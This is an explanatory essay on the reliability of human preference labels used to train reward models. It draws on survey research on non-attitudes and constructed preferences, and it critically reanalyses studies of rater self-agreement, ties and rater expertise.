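Firm and wavering raters can produce the same split, and they can also produce the same agreement rate, such as 63%. In a wavering crowd, A is the better response, and every rater picks it 75.5% of the time, independently of everyone else. Two of these raters will both pick A 57% of the time and both pick B 6% of the time, so they agree 63% of the time:

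$$0.755^2 + 0.245^2 = 0.63$$

In a divided crowd where 75.5% of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, two people picked at random will also agree 63% of the time, by the same calculation (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63).

| | Wavering crowd | Divided crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 63% | 63% |
| A majority of five picks A | 90% | 90% |
| One rater gives the same answer twice | 63% | 100% |
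| People with a settled preference for B | None | 24.5% |

A developer who is unhappy with the wavering crowd's labels should buy more of them for each pair, because a majority of five raters is right about 90% of the time. More labels don't solve the problem in the divided crowd, because a majority vote of five leaves out the preference of a quarter of the people, and a larger panel leaves it out more reliably.

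Averaging labels can't show whether raters make random mistakes or have lasting differences in preference. For some of OpenAI's summaries, Stiennon and colleagues took the majority label of three raters, which raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Random mistakes could explain this rise. If everyone, including the researchers, picks the better summary with the same probability, 72% agreement implies a probability of 83%, and a majority of three should match a researcher about 78% of the time. But the predicted rise would be exactly the same for a divided crowd in which 83% of people always prefer the same summary.

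A reward model's scores also can't show whether a split in the labels comes from raters who disagree with each other or from individual raters who are inconsistent, since the scores depend only on the split. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), most reward model training assumes that the probability of choosing A represents the preference of the whole population, and that each label is a random draw from that population. Taken literally, this assumption describes raters who disagree with each other.

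In either crowd, a reward model that always chose A would match 75.5% of the labels, even though raters match each other only 63% of the time. Agreement between raters is therefore not an upper limit on how well a model can do. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from the crowdworkers' labels.

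What does separate the crowds is asking the same people again. If rater $i$ chooses A with probability $p_i$, and those probabilities stay the same between the two rounds, then on average:

$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{agreement between raters} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The variance on the right measures how much raters differ in their tendencies. It is zero in the wavering crowd, where everyone has the same tendency. In the divided crowd, every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, the variance is 0.185, and the gap is 37 points. Real groups of raters will usually fall between these two cases.

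### Asking the same rater again

Few researchers collect the data for this subtraction. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched the main archive of research on language processing and found only 56 papers, out of more than 80,000, that reported how far raters agreed with themselves. They acknowledge that many of the other papers had no need to report this, but the number is still very low. More than half of the 56 papers were about machine translation.

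They then ran their own experiment. Crowdworkers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, and 16 of them repeated the whole set two weeks later. Two tasks required social judgements about whether a text was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective. The other two were about language, and required judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) and whether an expression refers to anything (anaphora). None of the tasks involved preferences between chatbot responses.

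| Task | Two raters agree | One rater agrees with their earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Overall, raters contradicted each other on 33.3% of items and contradicted themselves on 25.8%. If their tendencies didn't change between rounds, their own inconsistency accounted for about three-quarters of the disagreement between them, and stable differences between people accounted for the remaining 7.5 percentage points. Inconsistency was the larger source even on offensive language, where one might expect firm differences of opinion. The proportions might differ for ordinary data, because the researchers picked items on which earlier raters had disagreed.

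Abercrombie and colleagues propose using the two kinds of agreement to explain why raters differ on an item. If raters disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, the item is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the raters may have been careless. The proposal fits the arithmetic above, but their test did not support it. Two researchers classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these classifications had no significant relationship with the agreement figures (p = 0.26). However, the two researchers often disagreed on the classifications, with a kappa of 0.02 for anaphora and 0.47 at best, so the result may reflect the difficulty of recognising ambiguity more than a flaw in the proposal.

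A study of hate speech found much the same level of self-agreement. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 raters who spoke German and English judged 96 texts twice, at least two weeks apart. All 22 had passed every attention check. They agreed with their own earlier labels 74.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.49) and with each other 64.2% of the time. The majority label was more stable, staying the same for 88.4% of the texts.

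Individual raters varied widely around the average. The most consistent rater repeated 91.6% of their labels and the least consistent only 20%. A rater choosing at random between two options would repeat about half. The least consistent rater reversed most of their labels, which suggests a misunderstanding (perhaps of the answer buttons, whose order the researchers shuffled) rather than indifference. Measuring agreement between raters would have revealed a problem with some of the labels, but not that this person had answered in opposite ways on the two occasions.

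In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT, some of which drew on memories of their earlier conversations and recent life. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They chose the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

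These were close to ideal conditions. The raters were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what another user wanted, and three days is a short time. They still failed to repeat about a third of their preferences, though some of these changes were switches to "about the same" rather than reversals. The gap between strong and slight preferences makes sense, but with 46 comparisons of one kind and 29 of the other, it could easily be due to chance.

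The researchers responded by using only the 291 pairs with strong preferences for their reward model, which discarded more than half of the 673 labels that favoured one response. If the 73.9% is typical, about a quarter of the labels they kept would still change if the pairs were relabelled three days later.

Some judgements change less when raters repeat them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. They disagreed more about meaning and overall similarity than about form. When they scored a pair again after a substantial delay, their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. The raters seem to use the scale differently from one another, but each uses it fairly consistently. However, judging similarity is a different task from choosing the better response, and a small change in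 score can reverse a choice between two close options.

### Why repeats can mislead

A rater who remembers their first answer may repeat it without thinking again, which makes self-agreement look too high. In most of the 56 papers in the review, raters saw repeated items within the same session, when they are most likely to remember their answers. Earlier studies found that consistency falls as the time between ratings grows, which could be due to fading memory or real changes in raters' judgments. In the hate speech study, waiting longer than two weeks made no clear difference to consistency, although few raters returned much later than that.

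Learning lowers a rater's measured consistency. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had raters label the same texts before and after a long job identifying techniques of social influence, to study how their competence developed. A rater who improves at such a job will contradict some of their earlier labels. Similarly, a rater might prefer a response that wrongly says eggs can be frozen in their shells, then try it, find a cracked shell, and pick the other response when the question comes up again. The test counts this as inconsistency even though the second label is better.

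A developer can check whether a rater is learning by counting how often the rater's repeated labels change in each direction. When a rater wavers at random between two responses, switches from A to B are as common on average as switches from B to A, even if the rater usually picks A. If nearly all the changes go from the wrong answer to the right one, the rater has probably learned something.

A rater's labels can change in a pattern even when nobody can say which label is right. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided each myth in much the same places both times but gave many of the segments different labels. The labels still came in much the same order, shifted by one step. A simple count of matching labels would make these readings look more random than they were.

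People also change their minds for good reasons. A user may prefer a detailed answer on Monday and a short one on Thursday, when they are in a hurry, and both labels can correctly report their preference. Over longer periods, the views of whole populations may shift. Abercrombie and colleagues mention #MeToo as an event that could have changed the labels many people would give the same text.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI monitored this kind of drift without repeating individual items. In most batches, they included comparisons between a summary from the same fixed model and one by the person who wrote the post. They checked whether raters' overall preference between the two sources changed, and it generally stayed constant. This method takes little effort and can detect a change in the group's standards, but it will miss individual raters who change in opposite directions.

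Repeating questions can make raters less consistent. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that repeats make the job longer and more expensive, and that tired raters become careless and relax their standards. A drop in self-agreement at the end of a long session may be due only to the session's length.

The order of the responses also affects how consistent a rater appears. A rater who always picks the response on the right will agree with themselves on 100% of repeated pairs if the order stays the same, and on 0% if the developer reverses it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reversed the order for this reason, which seems a sensible default. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect either that stronger models had written more of the second responses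 or that the response people read last made a stronger impression. Repeating some of the pairs in reverse order would help show which explanation is right.

### When raters share a bias

Reversing the order of two responses can reveal that a rater favors a position, but not that the rater favors a feature of the responses, such as length. If every rater picks the longer answer, raw agreement, kappa and self-agreement will all be close to perfect, whether or not the longer answers are better.

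Bai and colleagues describe a real bias of this sort. They told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only helpful and honest responses, but the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A link makes an answer look well researched, and Anthropic hadn't expected its raters to do much fact-checking. If most raters are impressed by links and few click them, they will agree on the response with the dead link and choose it again if asked two weeks later.

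To detect an error like that, a developer has to compare the labels with something other than more labels. Klaus Krippendorff, after whom alpha is named, lists accuracy as a type of reliability, alongside stability over time and reproducibility by other people. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* explains that researchers measure accuracy by how far the labels deviate from a given standard. For many preference labels, no such standard exists for the whole response, but one often exists for parts of it. In Anthropic's case, a developer could have loaded each link and checked how often raters preferred responses with dead links.

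## Answers given without an opinion and preferences formed on the spot

When Abercrombie and colleagues asked raters the same questions two weeks apart, the raters changed about a quarter of their answers. Some may have had no opinion and guessed both times. Others may have formed an opinion while reading, and noticed different things the second time. Some questions may also have been so vague that raters interpreted them differently each time. Survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about how to tell these cases apart.

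### Opinions that people don't have

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, reports on interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Loyalty to a political party was far more stable.

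Converse proposed that the public consists roughly of people with a fixed view and people who guess. If a share $s$ has a fixed view and half of the guessers happen to repeat their answer, then:

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{13}{20}$$

This gives $s$ = 0.3. Out of 20 people, six have a view and 14 guess, and seven of the guessers give the same answer twice by luck. Seven of the 13 people whose answers look stable therefore have no opinion. One repeated label is weak evidence that a rater has an opinion, and a developer needs many repeats to tell whether a particular rater does.

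The main evidence for guessing was that answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers would have matched less often over the longer interval, whereas guesses would match equally often over both. The two-group model fitted best on a question about whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Converse thought this was probably the kind of issue that a typical citizen had "never thought about before and will never think about again except when being interviewed." Many people who rate chatbots are presumably in the same position when asked to judge how warmly a chatbot should greet users.

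### Achen's reply

Christopher Achen reanalysed the interviews in "Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response" (1975) and blamed the questions. He assumed that people do have positions, and that vague questions record them with a lot of error. The correlation between two interviews then depends on both the reliability of the question ($\rho$) and how stable people's real positions are ($s$). With three interviews, a simple version of the argument can separate them:

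$$r_{12} = \rho\, s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho\, s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho\, s_{12}\, s_{23}$$

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third gives $\rho$. If all three correlations are 0.4, then $\rho$ is 0.4 and both stabilities are 1, so nobody's real position has moved. After a correction of this kind, Achen found that people's positions were very stable. He also found that traits such as education and interest in politics explained little of the error, which is evidence against the idea that the error came from uninformed people guessing.

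Equal correlations fit both accounts. A person who guesses and a person with a firm view who finds the question unclear both appear as error, and the formula can't separate them. The same people answered consistently about their party, which could support Converse's view that people give stable answers when they know the subject, but questions about party loyalty are also clearer. Both explanations are probably right for some people and some questions.

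The dispute over whether inconsistent answers come from missing opinions or unclear questions affects what a developer should do with preference labels. If raters have no opinion, a clearer question won't produce one, and the developer should discard the labels or find other raters. If the question is at fault, the developer should rewrite it. The developer can test this by giving some raters a more specific question, such as which of two cover letter critiques is more likely to get the applicant an interview, and checking whether they repeat their answers more often when asked again.

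### Settling for an answer that will do

People also give poor answers to questions on which they do have an opinion. In "Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys" (1991), the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied Herbert Simon's term satisficing, which means settling for a good enough option, to survey respondents. To answer well, a person has to interpret the question, search their memory for relevant information, combine what they find into a judgement and report it. Weak satisficing means doing all of this carelessly, while strong satisficing means skipping the search and the combining and picking an answer that looks reasonable.

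Krosnick expected more satisficing when the task is difficult or the person is less able to do it or has little motivation. A rater comparing two long answers about tax at the end of a shift may meet all three conditions. The shortcuts he lists include taking the first acceptable option, agreeing with whatever the question asserts, giving every item the same rating, and saying "don't know".

Most of these shortcuts bias answers in one direction, so they add systematic error, and a rater who uses them can easily give the same answers when questions are repeated. High consistency therefore doesn't rule out satisficing, although low consistency is a sign of guessing.

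### Preferences built while answering

Paul Slovic reviewed a different body of evidence in "The Construction of Preference" (1995). He argued that people often form a preference when asked for it, rather than reporting a ranking they already have. How they are asked affects the preference they form, which draws on whatever considerations the question made salient.

In the best-known demonstration, from 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of gambles, and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In a typical pair, the safe gamble offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Of 173 people, 127 put a higher price on the risky gamble every time they had chosen the safe one. The usual explanation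 is that people focus more on the amounts of money when they name a price, and more on the chance of winning when they choose.

Such preference reversals matter to a developer who turns separate ratings into comparisons. A rater might score a detailed answer higher because the scale makes them think of thoroughness, yet pick the short one when choosing between them. The two formats mostly agree in the HelpSteer2 data, where Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between raters' preferences and the difference in helpfulness scores. But the raters scored both responses just before comparing them, which gave them reason to be consistent. Even so, the researchers found in early experiments that Bradley–Terry models trained on comparisons derived from ratings did less well than those trained on direct comparisons.

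A framing effect occurs when rewording a choice, without changing the facts, changes what people choose. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When another group was told that 400 people would die under that option, 22% chose it.

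In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold a mixture of considerations, some on each side of a question, and answer from whichever come to mind. A rater with seven reasons to prefer A and three to prefer B, who thinks of one at random, will pick A 70% of the time. The rater will look unreliable, though the 70% matches the balance of their reasons. Averaging many such labels would recover that balance, but averaging wouldn't help if the rater had no reasons at all.

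Nobody has a pre-existing view of a response that a chatbot wrote a minute ago, so every preference label records a preference formed at least partly on the spot. That alone doesn't make the label invalid. A label is less valid if the preference would have reversed after a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym.

### Four categories and four tests

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, the full version of their position paper, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) turn these ideas into a scheme for sorting labels.

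| Category | What the rater did | Warning sign | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answered without a preference because the task required an answer | Answers change when the item comes again | Discard it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Formed a preference from whatever stood out | Answers change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret the label cautiously |
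| Measurement artefact | Misread the task or misused the scale | Illogical answers, such as a high score for a response that only repeats the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Reported a real value or taste | Answers stay the same across the tests | Train on it, allowing for differences between people |

They propose four tests. The first repeats an item later and counts how often the rater gives the same answer. With two options, a result near 50% suggests guessing. On a 100-point scale, they allow a difference of up to 15 points. The second rewords an item without changing its meaning. For example, "Is this response helpful?" could become "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" would add a second criterion. The third reverses the order of the responses. The fourth checks whether a rater takes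 a consistent position on related items. A rater who favours bluntness about a cover letter might be expected to favour it about an essay, but could reasonably want gentleness about a bereavement.

None of the tests detects a rater who consistently reads "helpful" in a way the developer didn't intend. Ghafouri and colleagues also count this kind of misreading as a measurement artefact.

The first two tests need to be used together. Someone who guesses will fail both the repeat test and the rewording test, so a failure on reworded items doesn't by itself show that the wording mattered. Suppose raters give the same answer to 75% of exact repeats. The wording made a difference if they give the same answer to only 60% of reworded items, but not if that figure is also 75%. The paper concedes that repeats alone can't distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

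A developer could use the results to remove labels, give them less weight in training, or make the reward model less certain about some kinds of prompt. The cheapest version repeats 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. For a $5,000 project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250. The next version adds reworded variants for 10–15% of items. In the most thorough version, which roughly doubles the cost, the same raters redo 20–30% of items after one or two weeks, and the developer interviews 10 to 20 of them about how they understood the criteria.

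Ghafouri and colleagues say that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one rater's consistency, which seems optimistic. If a rater gives the same answer 74% of the time in the long run, the rate observed over 20 repeats could easily be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. With that range, researchers could identify somewho reverses most of their answers, but they would regularly mistake an ordinary rater for one who mostly guesses, or the reverse. A hundred repeats would narrow the range to about nine percentage points either side of 74%.

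### One greeting, three scores

The researchers reanalysed two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people from many countries held conversations with chatbots and scored the responses from 1 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of similar items scored by the same person, measuring similarity with text embeddings, which convert texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (19.9%).

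More than half of these pairs weren't repeats. The rater had seen the same prompt in 135 of the 136 pairs, but had also seen the same response in only 65. In the other 71, the rater may simply have liked one response better than the other.

A robustness check in the appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% (24,138 of 43,933 pairs). The paper doesn't explain why the number of pairs is so much larger. PRISM raters see responses from several chatbots to the same opening prompt, so the larger set may consist mostly of pairs of different responses to one prompt. If so, one would expect a 15-point gap from a rater with preferences.

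The researchers then narrowed the 136 pairs to the 44 in which the prompt, the response and the chatbot were all the same. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. One rater scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers sorted all 44 pairs by hand.

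| Kind of content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, but we can't use that figure to estimate how many preference labels are non-attitudes, because the table included only cases where the scores disagreed. To work out a rate, we would also need to know how many exact repeats got similar scores. Twenty-five non-attitudes would be alarming among 60 repeats but would hardly matter among 6,000. The researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate base rates. Some of the repeats with matching scores may also be non-attitudes,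 since a person with no view of greetings could give every one of them 50.

They treat the pattern in the table as evidence that their categories capture something real, but they assigned those categories partly by the kind of content. They called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference about the content. Greetings clearly fit that description, so it is not surprising that they were classed as non-attitudes.

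The scores of 10, 50 and 100 look like they came from someone with no opinion of the greeting. They could also have come from someone who had an opinion but moved the slider carelessly, or whose idea of a good score depended on the other chatbots' responses on the screen. Whatever the cause, a developer can easily leave greetings out of the preference data, or ask only whether a response is acceptable, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest.

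### Two requests about a reactor

In PluriHarms, the second dataset, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared individuals' scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. In 240 of 673 comparisons (35.7%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

This count includes many sensible answers. The embeddings had matched prompts that shared a topic but asked for different things. For example, one asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and another asked the same about teenagers of 14 to 16. Four of the seven pairs differed in substance like this, and the researchers themselves decided which prompt in each was worse. In 106 comparisons, raters scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. In their closer analysis, the researchers counted these 106 as consistent, but the 240 also include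 them.

In that closer analysis, 78 comparisons (11.6%) were inconsistent. In 31 of them, the rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. The other 47 had gaps of more than 30 points between prompts in the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent.

| Equivalent pair | Mean harm scores | Gaps over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
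| Finding weaknesses in an app, for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

One rater gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. The researchers infer that raters were reacting to the wording. The averages for the reactor pair support this, since a 15-point shift across the whole group is hard to attribute to random error. However, a single researcher judged the two prompts equivalent, and one could argue that they aren't. The first is a request for a rapid increase in reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the second is about maximising power output, which sounds less like sabotage.

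In the security pair, by contrast, individual raters' scores often moved a long way, but the averages are almost identical, so the wording didn't shift the group in either direction. Random error would produce the same result. To attribute the gaps to wording, we would need to know how far raters' scores move when they see the same prompt twice, and PluriHarms can't provide that.

The researchers also ran their own survey of 15 people, and two of them (about 13%) changed their score by at least 15 points after a rewording.

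All of this evidence concerns scores for single items, and in PluriHarms the items aren't responses. A rater who scores two responses at 90 and 80 on Monday and at 60 and 50 on Friday would look unstable in this analysis, but would have chosen the same one both times. Conversely, a three-point change could reverse a choice between two responses with similar scores without counting as an inconsistency. The data therefore don't show whether comparison labels are more or less stable than the scores.

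### Why consistent raters gave higher harm scores

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters at the median inconsistency ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and mean harm score was –0.65. The researchers conclude that unstable judgements are also more permissive, so a dataset that weights all raters equally will lean towards leniency.

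A rater who scores everything near 100 has little room to vary, so a link like this could appear without any difference in how carefully people judged. The appendix partly deals with this. For each rater, the researchers took the variance of the scores within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided it by the variance they would expect if they picked the same number of that rater's scores at random:

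$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the theme. If someone scores everything between 90 and 100, both variances are small, so the ratio doesn't automatically make them look consistent.

The correction fails for a rater who scores only the harmful themes near the top of the scale. For example, two raters might each score two harmless prompts at 0 and 10. On a harmful theme, the first scores a mild prompt 90 and a severe one 100, while the second scores them 40 and 100. The first rater then has a ratio of 0.02 and the second has 0.89, and the first also has the higher average score. This measure would therefore produce the reported pattern even if both raters would give every prompt the same score again a month later.

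The example also shows a more basic problem, which is that the ratio compares a rater's scores for different prompts and so penalises people for distinguishing mild requests from severe ones. The researchers read a low ratio as a sign of valid preferences, but a rater who reacts to the topic and ignores the details could just as easily produce one.

PluriHarms repeatedly sampled five raters for each of its 150 prompts. When it left out the less consistent half of raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, according to the main text. The appendix reports 17 changed prompts with only the more consistent raters and 11 with only the less consistent ones. Seventeen prompts would be about 11%, so the 18.6% figure seems to combine both counts. The less consistent raters gave lower harm scores, so leaving them out will turn some verdicts to "harmful"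 whether or not they are unreliable. A developer who applied this filter would train on a stricter set of opinions.

The researchers tested race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological factors in 97 raters, and found that these traits had only tiny effects on the ratio. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation in the ratio, and lasting differences between raters for about a ninth. The researchers conclude that developers can't solve the problem by screening out certain kinds of people. Achen used a similar result to argue that the questions were at fault. Here, though, the themes may differ simply because some contain a wider range of prompts than others.

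### What the researchers say to critics

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors they describe follow the wording and design of the task, so the errors won't cancel out. This is their reply to critics who may say that the errors are noise, which reward models already allow for. They are open to richer noise models that represent such errors explicitly. The reactor pair supports their argument, but the security pair doesn't.

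Another explanation is inattention. The researchers argue against it because PluriHarms had excluded people who failed attention checks, the remaining raters scored unambiguous prompts sensibly, and inattention wouldn't affect only the reworded pairs. But people can score an unambiguous prompt correctly at a glance. A rater who skims would do well on the question about Goldman Sachs and badly on two technical requests about a reactor, which roughly matches the data.

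In response to the objection about cost, they point to the cheap version of their tests. Another objection is that chatbots trained on preference labels work well. They offer three possible explanations, without claiming to know which is right: the faulty labels may do little harm in ordinary use, models may learn the right patterns despite them, or the human evaluations that rate these chatbots well may share the labels' faults.

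They also don't claim that their tests improve training. Whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent labels produces a better reward model "remains an open empirical question". There is some reason to doubt that it does, since Stiennon and colleagues' reward model got worse when they dropped low-confidence labels. The case for adding repeats to a dataset is already good, because they are cheap and measure label consistency, which most developers don't know, but the case for using them to decide which labels to delete is weaker.

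### Should raters be able to say "no preference"?

Developers can avoid non-attitudes by letting raters say that they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering options such as "unsure" or "cannot judge" and not penalizing raters for using them. If many raters choose one of these options for the same item, the developer learns that the item is ambiguous or the criteria are unclear.

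For NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues required raters to prefer one response, with no option to call the two equally good. They wanted to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make raters look harder for differences. Raters could still skip a task they were unable to judge, or mark a pair as invalid if both responses were too bad to compare.

Surveys give some support to the worry about evasion. Krosnick and several colleagues tested it in 2002 with nine experiments in three household surveys. People with less education and people who put in little effort were the most likely to choose "no opinion", and people chose it more often for questions late in the survey. Offering the option didn't make answers more consistent over time, as it should have if it had mainly removed guesses. It seems that many people who choose "no opinion" have one and would report it if pressed.

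Wang and colleagues found that when two responses had the same helpfulness score, the combined label still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. They offer this as evidence that forcing a choice reveals real differences, but guessing could produce a similar figure. If three raters each guess which response is slightly better, they will all agree 25% of the time, and any split averages out to no preference. NVIDIA keeps only the three labels closest to each other, which raises the chance that they all agree to 62.5% with four raters and 100% with five.

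The harm from a forced choice depends on how raters break ties. If they guess at random, the labels will split evenly over many similar pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model will correctly learn that the scores are close. If they choose the longer response whenever they see no difference, the model will learn to reward length.

Developers who do allow ties can train on them. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model by adding a threshold, $t$, that the difference in scores has to overcome:

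$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B - t)}}$$

The formula for B is the same with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With a threshold of 0.5, raters call two responses a tie 24% of the time when their scores are equal and 11% of the time when their scores differ by 2. A tie is therefore evidence that two responses are about equally good, and training on it moves their scores closer together.

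Raters need separate buttons for "About the same" and "I can't tell". When a rater reads two short emails and finds them equally good, the reward model should learn from that judgement. But a rater who can't follow either of two mathematical proofs hasn't judged them, and if that rater has to press the same button, the reward model will learn to give similar scores to a correct proof and a flawed one.

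## Rater competence: what credentials, training and tests of skill add

A rater who can't follow a mathematical proof may not realize that they can't. The rater who picked the wrong answer about freezing eggs probably didn't realize they were missing something either, so an "I can't tell" button wouldn't have helped.

### What a rater has to be good at

Competence depends on the task. To compare the two answers about eggs, a rater needs to know something about freezing food or be willing to look it up, and to read English well and attentively enough to see that the answers conflict. They also have to suspect that a fluent, friendly answer could be wrong. A careful teenager with a search engine might do this better than a tired food scientist.

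A credential, such as a degree or a licence, is evidence that someone has the knowledge. It is much weaker evidence that they will still apply that knowledge after 200 comparisons in a week. The credential may also be in a neighbouring field. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, hired six physicians through Upwork to judge answers to patients' questions about general primary care. All six had treated patients, but the specialties they reported included pathology and radiology. The researchers also ran two pilot studies, in which the physicians had to explain any ratings that differed widely from the others'.

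Factual expertise also doesn't make a rater the authority on what a user needs. Recruiters who compare critiques of a cover letter will probably give better labels than other raters on accuracy, but may give worse ones on the critiques' tone, because only the applicant knows whether they can take blunt criticism that day.

### How developers choose raters

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI tested candidate raters on the work itself. They flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers' answers. The researchers also graded the candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts, and the candidates reported which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognise.

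This screening didn't visibly raise agreement among raters. The raters whose labels OpenAI kept out of training hadn't taken the test, and they agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened raters did. The test may still have helped select people who handled sensitive prompts well, which was much of its purpose. But a test that rewards agreement with researchers will also favour candidates who share their opinions.

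NVIDIA relied more on credentials for HelpSteer3-Preference. Raters of science prompts needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of other languages had to be fluent. Ordinary raters skipped any prompt that required understanding non-trivial code. All raters could check facts with a search engine, but they could not use a language model. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models, and take this as a sign that specialists' labels remain valuable.

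After filtering, weighted kappa was nearly the same for science (0.894), code (0.897) and general prompts (0.896), so it is unclear from these figures what the specialists added. They may have judged hard questions as consistently as the other raters judged easier ones, or the filter may have pushed every subset to about the same level of agreement. The science and general pools also had a very similar mix of countries, with 59% and 57% of raters in the United States and 17% of each in Britain, so some people may have worked in both.

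None of this shows whether the specialists were more often correct. To find out, NVIDIA would have to give both pools the same science prompts and check the answers they chose against a reliable source.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same conversations

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, gave experts and crowdworkers the same 200 conversations, in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts answered up to nine questions about each conversation, such as whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's feelings. The 21 questions came from four rating schemes.

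The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts. (The paper's discussion section gives 0.20 for the second figure, but the results for the individual questions support 0.33.) The comparison probably favors the crowdworkers slightly, because the researchers compared their ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings, which contains less random error than one expert's.

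Experts and crowdworkers sometimes disagreed about the basic meaning of a reply. In one conversation, the supporter replied that "we all wish things were different". Experts saw this as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, and the others marked the reply as validating, as encouraging the person to say more, or as showing understanding. In 48% of the conversations where the experts' median rating identified a dismissive response, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, but no two experts disagreed in that way.

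Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't bring them up to the experts' level. One likely reason is that crowdworkers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and averaging can't correct a leniency they share. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay people give credit for good intentions, while experts judge the words.

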